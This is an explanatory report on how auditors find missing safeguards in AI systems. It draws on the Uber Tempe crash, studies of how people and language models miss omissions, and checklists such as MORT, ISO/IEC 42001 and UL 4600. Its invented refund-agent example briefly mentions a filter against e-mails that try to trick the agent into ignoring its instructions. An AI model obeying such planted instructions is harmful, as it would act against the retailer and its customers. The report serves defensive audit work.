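# Detecting missing safeguards in AI system audits

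## What it means for a safeguard to be missing

An audit of an AI system examines whether the system and the organisation around it meet a stated requirement, and is usually done by someone who did not build the system. In most audits, the auditor looks for faults, such as a harmful answer, a failed test or a bug in the code. An auditor can also look for omissions, which are things that should be in place but are not. This report is mainly about missing safeguards. A safeguard is anything people put in place to prevent, detect or limit harm. It can be technical, like an automatic brake, or organisational, like a rule that two people must ride in a test car. Accountants and security engineers often call a safeguard a "control".

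### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, and that system was driving. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings twenty months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the report gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

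The investigators also found no relevant defects in the brakes, lights, suspension or electrical systems, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The system was working as designed when the car hit the pedestrian. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency but held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber's engineers had built in to avoid violent manoeuvres at false alarms. Even after the delay it did not brake hard, because the engineers had set it to do so only when that would prevent the collision altogether.

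The investigators found that many safeguards were missing. Uber's group had no formal safety plan, no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators encountered jaywalkers on the job.

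Uber had also removed or neglected other safeguards. The Volvo left the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered Volvo's and Uber's systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking active, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, the standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched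 the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers.

The operator was still a cause of the death, since the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. If the factory braking had been on, or a second person had been in the car, her inattention might not have killed anyone.

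### Terms

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, for example a vehicle not keeping a safe distance from obstacles. It separates hazards from their causes, so "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" do not count as hazards. The distinction matters in an audit because a long, careful list of possible component failures can still leave out a dangerous state that arises when every component is working.

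A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The practice is old: Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Inside the safety case sits the assurance argument, the chain of claims and reasons that links the evidence to the top claim. One common layout, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adopts, separates claims, arguments and evidence. The middle element is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence supports it. (Specialists call a specific doubt that would undermine a claim, a reason or a piece of evidence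 a "defeater".)

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in theirs.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent outsiders with access to confidential information verify a frontier AI company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying claims will reveal if the company promised a safeguard but never built it. If nobody at the company thought of a safeguard, no claim will mention it, so the auditor needs the standards to discover that it is missing.

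### Why an absence needs a standard of comparison

One example is enough to prove that a system has a flaw. If a chatbot gives a user instructions for making a nerve agent, the auditor can show the transcript, and nobody needs a theory of what chatbots ought to contain to see the problem. Safety engineers call this an error of commission, meaning that something is present and wrong. An error of omission leaves the auditor no such example to show, and the auditor can find it only by comparing the system with a statement of what should be there.

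Whether the Tempe car was missing a safeguard depends on the standard used. The car lacked nothing that US federal vehicle standards required. Those standards did not require emergency braking, so switching it off broke no federal rule, and no federal standard for automated driving systems existed. Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing. The investigators identified missing safeguards by using other standards. One was the set of four components that aviation regulators expect in a safety management system: safety policy, risk management, continual checking that the safeguards work, and training and communication. They also compared the car with Volvo's factory-fitted equipment, and Uber's conduct with its own written policies and its earlier practice of sending out two people. Readers can therefore learn little from an auditor's report that nothing is missing unless they know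 what the auditor used for comparison.

In US financial auditing, a control can be called missing only in relation to a written objective. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, an auditor judges each control against a "control objective", a specific target that the control should meet. A deficiency in design exists when a control necessary to meet the objective is missing, or when an existing control would fail to meet it even if it worked as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed, or when the person running it lacks the authority or skill to do so.

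A second logical difference is that one good comparison can establish that a particular safeguard is missing, but no number of successful checks can establish that nothing is missing. That claim covers everything that could matter, including things nobody has yet imagined, and a single counterexample refutes it. The PCAOB does not require auditors of company accounts to find every deficiency below the most serious grade. It also tells them not to issue a report stating that they noted none, because the audit gives no assurance that they found them all. Company accounts are a far more settled subject than AI agents, so auditors of AI agents should also hesitate to make such a statement. Proving that a set of safeguards is adequate raises separate difficulties.

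### Four kinds of absence

"Missing" covers several situations that call for different searches and different repairs. Four are worth separating, and each needs a name.

1. *Unidentified hazard*: nobody has noticed that the system can get into a particular harmful state.
2. *Unspecified safeguard*: someone has identified the hazard, but nobody has specified anything to deal with it.
3. *Coverage gap*: someone has specified a safeguard, but it does not operate everywhere it should.
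4. *Evidence gap*: the safeguard operates, but nobody has evidence that it is enough.

Leveson and Thomas recount an episode that illustrates an unidentified hazard. During a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The weapons software was designed to substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody involved knew that it could. No component had failed, and testing the software against its specification would not have revealed a problem, because the specification included the substitution feature.

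Jaywalking in Tempe was a different case, because Uber had identified it. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped out like pedestrians, but its software contained nothing that anticipated jaywalkers. An auditor who treats the software as the whole system would call this an unspecified safeguard. If the operator counts as part of the system, then the operator was the safeguard, and what was missing was a good reason to think that one person watching a mostly reliable machine would be enough. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at this task, and it concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. How the auditor classifies the gap therefore depends on where they draw the system's boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, name narrow boundaries as a cause of failure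 in complex systems, because analysts look at the equipment or the algorithm and leave out the people and organisations that the service depends on.

The Volvo's emergency braking had a coverage gap because it was switched off whenever the computer was driving. An inspector who tested it with a person at the wheel would have passed it, since it worked then. Uber's camera reviews also had a coverage gap. Supervisors used them to catch 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so the reviews worked when they were done, but supervisors apparently never reviewed the operator who crashed.

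Evidence gaps are the easiest to overlook, because the safeguard is there and nothing has gone wrong. The PCAOB warns auditors that finding no errors in the accounts does not show that the control against errors is effective, so they must test the control directly. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the literature on safety cases for advanced AI makes a similar mistake, presenting a model as safe to deploy because the developer can find nothing wrong with it at that point. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, base their case on design decisions they made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and use test flights as one part of the support. A developer could reply that the comparison is unfair, since nobody designs a language model's behaviour piece by piece. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that engineers lack a detailed understanding of how a learned model works. That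 explains why evidence gaps are common in AI, but the evidence is still missing.

Aviation accidents give some evidence of where the worst omissions occur. Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps, including requirements validation, which establishes that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards, and verification, which establishes that the system as built meets those requirements. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have attributed all of them to requirements validation, sometimes together with earlier steps such as hazard analysis. Their example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. In the terms above, the aircraft were built to specification, and the fatal omissions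 were unidentified hazards and unspecified safeguards. This record only partly applies to AI, because aviation firms verify their software by slow and expensive methods that they understand well, whereas verifying a learned model is an unsolved problem. An AI auditor therefore has to consider failures of verification as well as of requirements validation.

### A running example: the refund agent

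An invented system makes these distinctions easier to follow. A retailer uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions through other software, to read customers' e-mails and issue refunds. The retailer has given it three safeguards:

- a filter that screens incoming e-mails for malicious messages, such as ones that try to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions;
- a cap that blocks any single refund above $100;
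- a log that records every decision the agent makes.

Suppose that an auditor tests all three safeguards and finds no faults, a better result than any real auditor could expect. She sends 200 malicious e-mails, and the filter stops every one. She has the agent attempt refunds of $100.01, $250 and $5,000, and the cap blocks them all. She compares a week of the agent's decisions with the log and finds each one recorded correctly.

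She now knows that the filter stops the kinds of malicious message she sent, that no single refund exceeds $100, and that the log is complete. The retailer wants to conclude that the agent is safe, but that also requires that no serious harm can occur while all three safeguards are working properly. Her tests can't establish this, because even if such a harm were possible, the filter would still stop all 200 messages, the cap would still block the large refunds, and the log would still be complete. Sending 10,000 malicious e-mails instead of 200 would give her more confidence in the filter, but no more evidence that the three safeguards are enough.

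Brundage and colleagues call this sort of mistake an abstraction error, in which the auditor evaluates one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the risk of the whole. They are writing about whole companies, where the risk depends on hardware and governance as well as models, but an auditor can make the same error with a system that has three safeguards. Leveson and Thomas explain that safety depends on how components interact, and that accidents can happen even when no component has failed and all of them meet their requirements.

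The retailer's design document lists three safeguards, and the agent has all three, so nothing is missing by that standard. To find out whether the document should have listed more, the auditor needs a standard that doesn't come from the list.

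## How well people and language models notice omissions

The refund agent's auditor began with the retailer's list of three safeguards. Psychologists have studied how people reason from an incomplete list, and computer scientists have more recently run similar tests on language models. Both people and models do badly, though perhaps for different reasons.

### People and incomplete lists

The classic experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The tree's seven main branches were a weak battery, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition system, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Each branch listed more specific causes.

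The researchers showed the full tree to one group of experienced mechanics and asked them to imagine 100 cars that would not start and estimate how many belonged under each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that was missing three branches. Cars still fail for the missing reasons, so the second group should have put all of those cases under "all other problems".

Suppose, for illustration, that the first group put 40 cases under the three branches and 6 under "all other problems". The second group, for whom the researchers had removed those three branches, should then put 46 under "all other problems". In the experiment, the mechanics' figure for "all other problems" rose by only about half as much as it should have. In this example, it would rise from 6 to 26, and the other 20 cases would end up under the branches still on the page. Students who were not mechanics did much worse,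 so expertise helped.

The experiment is limited because it used the first group's estimates as the standard, and nobody compared them with records of why cars actually fail to start. People tend to give a category a higher total when they see it split into parts, so the mechanics with the full tree may have overestimated the three branches. The result shows that people's judgement of a risk depends on which causes the list mentions, but not which group was more accurate. That dependence is enough to worry an auditor, since the company under audit usually writes the list of hazards.

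It is less clear why people make this mistake. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) set out to test three explanations. The first is availability: people don't think of causes they can't see. The second is ambiguity: people are unsure where a cause belongs and may count a starter fault as a battery problem. If so, the experiment exaggerates how much they overlook. The third is credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. An auditor can reduce the credibility effect by writing her own list of hazards before she reads the company's. Availability is harder to deal with, because her list will also lack any hazards she can't think of.

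### Language models and deleted text

Companies increasingly use language models to check documents and grade the output of other models, so it matters whether these models notice omissions. The simplest test is to delete part of a text and show a model both versions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran 4,302 of these tests on poems, number sequences and code changes submitted to GitHub. They deleted about a tenth of the lines and asked the model to list exactly the missing ones. Because the model had the original, it did not need to judge what the text ought to contain.

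They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the lines named that really were missing) with recall (the share of the missing lines that the model named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole original would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 18%. The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

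Language models find added lines more easily than missing ones. Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models with insertions, adding lines from a public Harry Potter dataset at the same rate as the earlier deletions. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. With deletions, the same models averaged between 35.5% and 66.9% across all the material.

Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss omissions because of how these models process text. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each position in a text can draw on information at other positions. A deleted line occupies no position, so the model cannot attend to it as it can to an inserted line. To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put a mark reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and that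 of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. These gains fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the marks also showed how many lines were missing and where, which would help almost any reader.

Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for audits because an auditor is often looking for one important omission in a long document.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a leading model now, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The task can also be solved easily without attention. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could do it by comparing the two versions, and a model that can run code can write such a program itself. They also warn that a high score on their benchmark would not show that a model can handle omissions in general. A comparison program needs the complete original, and nobody has a complete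 version of the refund agent's design document to compare with the real one.

### Omissions without an original

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) studies a case closer to an audit. Many doctors now use "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A second language model, called a judge, often checks the draft against a transcript of the conversation. In three earlier audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. The judge can compare the note with the transcript, but not line by line. It has to work out which facts from a rambling conversation belong in the note, and whether the note contains them in some form.

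Fox and colleagues first needed notes they knew were complete. They considered using notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of practice consultations, but all 98 notes they examined differed materially from the consultation transcripts. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind in the collection for which they give a breakdown. An auditor who used those notes as the standard would not have noticed when other notes left out the same facts. The researchers instead had a model extract the facts from each transcript, had other models check the extraction, and repaired the notes to match. They then made 500 pairs, each containing a repaired note and a copy with one error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202.

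The researchers tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge checked only whether the note was accurate, or also whether it was complete. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the answers combined. The researchers then measured how often the judge rated the flawed note below the correct version, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

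In practice, a judge sees a single note, with no correct version to compare it with. In that setting, the design with the highest paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no judges that checked for completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete notes.

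Better instructions barely helped judges notice omissions. The researchers' company, Composo, sells evaluation tools, and the prompt for its own judge contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help the judge tell the notes apart, and replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the paired score on omissions only to 0.556. The researchers also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the higher-scoring versions, but the gains disappeared on consultations the software had not seen. Letting an ordinary judge reason at length before answering raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes. It improved detection of added and altered facts by more, which widened the gap between the two kinds of error.

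The difference also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models answer keys to correct, each meant to list every word with a given meaning. The researchers had added two wrong words to some keys, removed two right ones from others, and left the rest alone. Two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family caught 71% and 86% of the added words but only 10% and 15% of the omissions, a ratio of roughly six or seven to one. The largest Qwen2.5 model found 38% of the omissions, which lowered the ratio to 2.3, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every key that was already correct.

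OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored much better before false alarms were subtracted. Chen and colleagues gave it an easier version of the task, with 15 words and a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter", so that it could find any omission by checking each word in turn. It caught 94% of the extras and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct keys and additions to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, its score was 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the second figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On the original task with word meanings, it proposed additions to correct keys more often than it found real omissions. A model that always suggests an addition will sometimes be right, so tests of whether a model can spot missing safeguards should also include some complete documents.

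People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, into which the researchers had inserted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The comparison is only suggestive, because the physicians were doing a different task with different documents, and Fox and colleagues did not test people themselves. The physicians' results are compatible with the fault-tree result, which concerned estimates of probability rather than the detection of errors. The physicians may have caught omissions about as often as factual errors because they know from practice what such a message should contain. An auditor of AI agents has much less experience to draw on.

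None of the models in these two studies is among the strongest now available. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models have replaced GPT-5.1. Fox and colleagues used one model from OpenAI's GPT family for their main results and repeated part of the work with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have come out since their study appeared in August 2026. The choice of model matters. In one design, Gemini caught about 20% of the notes with omissions while flagging fewer than 4% of the complete notes, which no GPT-based design of that kind achieved. But it was still far better at detecting additions than omissions, with paired scores of 0.95 and 0.96 for additions and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions in the two designs tested. Current models probably do better than any of these, but they may still be worse at detecting omissions than additions.

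### Turning an open question into closed checks

Fox and colleagues did find something that helped. They stopped asking the judge whether anything was missing and broke the task into steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter clinically, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by how serious it would be to lose them.
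3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The question in step 3 is closed, because it names a particular thing to look for and has a small set of possible answers. An open question such as "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing particular to search for. The model in step 1 does not receive the note, so a gap in the note can't influence the list.

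One prompt from the prompt-rewriting software used much the same procedure, but in a single answer. It had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. The prompt failed at first because the judge had no room to reason. When the researchers let the judge reason at length, this version became the best detector in the study. It cost about 5 cents a note, a tenth as much as the four-step version.

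| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, score from 0 to 10, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Open question, yes or no, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List of facts, then a separate check of each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in a single answer | 36.9% | 6.2% |

These are real improvements, but the best method still misses nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes.

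The list accounts for only part of the gain. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact, with a similar list, raised it to 0.79. How the verdicts were combined also mattered. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and flawed notes 92.9%, so an average hardly separates them. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 2.7 times as many omissions as using a cut-off on the average, with the same rate of false alarms. An AI system with 37 of 38 expected safeguards would likewise score 97%, even if the missing one were the only thing that would prevent a disaster.

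The test may favour the four-step method, since the researchers built their benchmark in a similar way, by listing facts and then checking notes against them. Their best evidence against this is that a cruder method, with separately written prompts and a different model to extract the facts, was about as good at ranking the flawed notes below their twins. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the four-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The physician sided with the four-step method every time, but was also one of the paper's authors, and no outside clinician has labelled the omissions in the benchmark.

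The method also has weaknesses an auditor would need to plan for. The four-step version is poor at detecting false additions, because an invented fact doesn't remove a real one, so it needs an ordinary judge running beside it. Neither version reliably detected when a fact was missing from its proper place if the note mentioned it elsewhere. Of 57 such cases, the four-step version caught none and the single-answer version caught four. A safety document can have the same flaw, for example if it mentions a shutdown procedure in the introduction but never specifies one in the operations section.

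The thresholds also failed to carry over to notes from commercial scribes. The single-answer method flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of the notes in which an earlier review had confirmed no fault. After the researchers reset the threshold for these notes, it flagged 32% and 5%, respectively. The earlier review may have missed some omissions, so the false-alarm rates of 44% and 5% could be too high.

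For the refund agent, the auditor could replace "Are any safeguards missing?" with questions such as "Does the design name a person who can switch the agent off?" and "Does it specify how the retailer recovers a refund paid in error?" She, or a model she uses, would answer each question separately and quote the passage that supports the answer. Checklists in other kinds of audit work the same way.

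### Omissions from the list itself

A closed check can find only the omissions that someone thought to list. This was a minor problem in the clinical study. On 27 researcher-written practice consultations, the model extracted 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had recorded, which was possible because the transcripts contained every fact that mattered. No document contains every safeguard that a refund agent needs, so whoever writes that list must draw on knowledge and imagination.

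Chen and colleagues measured how much harder it is to produce a list than to judge its items. In one task, they showed a model 15 words and a simple rule. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.93 when asked about the words one at a time, but 0.67 when asked to list all the words that satisfied the rule. With reasoning on, it scored 0.98 on both, nearly closing the gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have also surpassed, nearly closed it too. Models could also avoid the problem by writing a short program to apply the rule. Even small Qwen2.5 models scored about 0.98 or higher this way.

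Both solutions rely on a short rule for deciding what belongs on the list. Reasoning was less dependable without one. Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests for computer programs from a plain-language description, then compared the tests' verdicts with the models' own judgements of the same programs. Reasoning cut the gap between the two from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not reduce it for GPT-5.1.

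Some audit questions have a compact rule, such as "Which refunds in the past year bypassed the cap?" The auditor should have a program answer that one from the payment records. There is no such rule for "What could go wrong when an AI agent issues refunds?" Asking a model the same question many times and pooling the answers reduces omissions but doesn't eliminate them. When Chen and colleagues pooled ten lists of synonyms from each Qwen2.5 model, the combined lists still contained at most 55% of the words in the reference dictionary. The dictionary was incomplete, but that can't explain why the models missed words that were in it.

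Reviewing the list does not necessarily reveal what is missing either. Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can see an item that doesn't belong and challenge it, but has to think of a missing item before asking about it. If reviewers only strike items from a list of hazards, each round makes the list more accurate but leaves every omission in place. Reviewers should therefore have to propose additions too, although GPT-5.1's false alarms show that someone will then have to sort the useful proposals from the rest. The same applies to models that search a safety case for unanswered doubts.

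Checklists may also make auditors overconfident. In the fault-tree experiment, the mechanics who saw the shortened tree underestimated what it left out, even though it had a branch for "all other problems". An auditor who has just answered 40 closed questions may likewise feel more certain that nothing is missing than she would have with no list. She can reduce this risk by drawing up her questions before she reads the company's documents, just as the model in the clinical study listed the facts before it was given the note. She should also record where each question came from, so that other people can see which sources she used and suggest others.

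## Comparing a system with a list of expected safeguards

The refund agent's auditor doesn't have to write every question herself. Standards bodies, certification companies and researchers publish lists of the safeguards they expect to find, and she can compare the system with one of them. Auditors call this a gap analysis, and researchers score companies' frontier safety frameworks in much the same way. It has five steps:

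1. *Choose the list.* The auditor picks a list that suits the system and notes which edition she used.
2. *Decide which items apply.* A list for the whole industry will include items that make no sense for a particular system.
3. *Justify each exclusion.* She writes down why she left an item out. Otherwise nobody can later tell an item she rejected from one she forgot.
4. *Look for evidence of each item.* A written policy shows that someone specified a safeguard. To show that it operates, she needs records or tests.
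5. *Record what is absent.* She keeps the items she knows to be missing apart from those she could not check.

### The Management Oversight and Risk Tree

One of the most thorough lists of this kind came out of the American nuclear programme. Around 1970, a predecessor of the US Department of Energy paid W. G. Johnson, who had recently retired as general manager of the National Safety Council, to study how to investigate accidents and measure safety. Johnson argued that investigators should first describe an ideal safety system, because they would then know what information to look for after an accident. According to Knox and Eicher's *MORT User's Manual* (1992), he published a first version in 1971 and spent two years testing it with staff at a reactor testing station in Idaho. The second version appeared in 1973. According to the NRI Foundation, which publishes material on the method, its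 main text ran to 450 pages and the MORT tree diagram served as an index to it.

The Management Oversight and Risk Tree, or MORT, is laid out like a fault tree, the kind of diagram the mechanics saw in the car experiment. It starts at the top with a loss that has happened or that an auditor wants to prevent. The branches below group more than 1,500 specific elements of an ideal safety programme under nearly 100 broader problems. Knox and Eicher turn the elements into questions. Under emergency response, for example, they ask whether there was a plan, whether the people who needed it had it and had practised it, and whether the practice was realistic.

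An analyst who finds a fault under any element gives the verdict "less than adequate" (LTA in the diagram). This covers both missing and weak safeguards. If the analyst checked only whether an emergency plan existed, a useless plan would pass. The company can't tell from the verdict alone whether to write a plan or improve the one it has, so the analyst should also record which is needed.

Knox and Eicher suggest marking up the MORT chart with coloured pencils. Every box starts as blue, meaning that the analyst needs more information. She colours a box red if she finds a deficiency and green if the element looks adequate, and crosses it out in black if it doesn't apply. If she can't get enough information, the box stays blue. The scheme is a gap analysis on a single sheet of paper, and its best feature is the starting colour, because any element she never checks stays visibly unresolved.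 An auditor who starts from "no problem found" will pass those elements by default.

The tree also has separate main branches for "oversights and omissions" and for "assumed risks", which managers have knowingly accepted. Every contributing factor starts on the oversights branch. The analyst may move it to the other branch only if it is a specific, named risk that someone has analysed and that a manager with the authority to accept it has accepted. Acceptable reasons include that the risk is small, that nobody can eliminate it (a hurricane, for instance), or that the remedy costs too much for the harm it would prevent.

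Uber deliberately reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, but crash investigators concluded that it had not adequately recognised the danger. Under Johnson's rule, the danger therefore counts as an oversight, even though a manager might describe it as a risk the company chose to run, because accepting a risk requires knowing what it is.

The oversights branch divides again, into the specific controls that failed and the management system behind them. Knox and Eicher advise looking for a corresponding management fault behind each failed control. In the Tempe case, an analyst who noted that nobody had reviewed the operator's recordings would then ask who should have assigned the reviews and checked that they took place.

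Knox and Eicher report that an accident report often seems complete on first reading, but its gaps become obvious when the reader rereads it with the diagram. This observation comes from people who taught the method, not from a controlled comparison. Knox and Eicher also acknowledge that judging an element "less than adequate" is partly subjective, and that even well-qualified newcomers are likely to find the diagram somewhat overwhelming. The diagram is long partly because it deliberately repeats some hazards in case the analyst misses them the first time.

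### ISO/IEC 42001 and its statement of applicability

The standard that companies are most likely to use for AI today is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses. Its Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). European and British standards bodies adopted it in 2026 without changing its requirements, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), so the 2023 text is still current.

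Under the standard, an organisation first assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs. It then compares those controls with the list in Annex A to verify that it has not omitted a necessary one. This order prevents Annex A from influencing the organisation's initial choice of controls. The standard also states that Annex A is not exhaustive, and requires the organisation to consider whether it needs further controls.

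The organisation records the result in a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Managers must also approve the remaining risks, much as they must under MORT. The software company SAP publishes its statement, which compares its controls with Annex A. Publication helps outsiders because they can't challenge an exclusion they don't know about.

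The rules for exclusions let an organisation leave out a control if its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. If the assessment overlooked a hazard, the organisation can exclude the control that would have dealt with it, and the exclusion will look justified. Suppose the retailer never considered that its agent might harm customers by wrongly refusing refunds. It could decide that it needs no channel for outsiders to report problems, and cite the risk assessment as the reason. An auditor therefore has to check the risk assessment itself, as well as whether the organisation gave a reason for the exclusion.

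The choice of list also affects whose losses count. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, whereas prEN 18286, a draft European standard written for the EU's AI Act, manages risk to people outside it. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess consequences for individuals and societies. But the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and a retailer may well care more about paying out too much than about refusing customers too often.

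### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The first edition came out in 2020. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the addition of self-driving trucks. The third edition is 291 pages long, and the catalogue entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) lists it as current.

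The standard requires the developer to write a safety case and supplies long lists of "prompt elements", which are topics the safety case has to consider. They include changes in the vehicle's surroundings and in the types of object it meets. The developer must consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it, according to the scope statement reproduced by GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue. The vehicle doesn't have to work perfectly in every situation on the list.

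A company could respond to a prompt about pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, for example, by saying that a human operator will brake, instead of writing software to handle them. It would have to put that answer and its reasons in writing, and an assessor could then ask for evidence that one operator is enough. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 mostly helps an auditor notice that a safeguard is missing, whereas a prompt can also alert the company to a hazard that nobody there had considered.

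In the extract available from ANSI, the American standards institute, UL 4600 describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. It also describes its prompt lists as non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add to them. The first edition required developers to keep a log of hazards but, according to Underwriters Laboratories, let them use any reasonable method to find the hazards.

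### Lists for AI agents

Lists made specifically for AI agents are newer. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) contains a catalogue that links each risk to technical controls and grades the controls by importance. An organisation must adopt the "cardinal" controls as they stand, should adopt or adapt the "standard" ones, and should consider the "best practice" ones for high-risk systems. An auditor using these grades can fail an agent that lacks one cardinal control, however many other controls it has. The catalogue comes with a warning that significant risk is likely to remain even after an organisation adopts several controls.

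AIUC-1 is a standard against which companies can certify the AI agents that businesses deploy. It is much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that AIUC-1 has dedicated controls for hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, while ISO/IEC 42001 never mentions them. The closest control in the older standard requires organisations to define how they will verify and validate their systems, but does not specify a method. Certification under AIUC-1 begins with a gap assessment, after which the company fixes what is missing. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to a June 2026 article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

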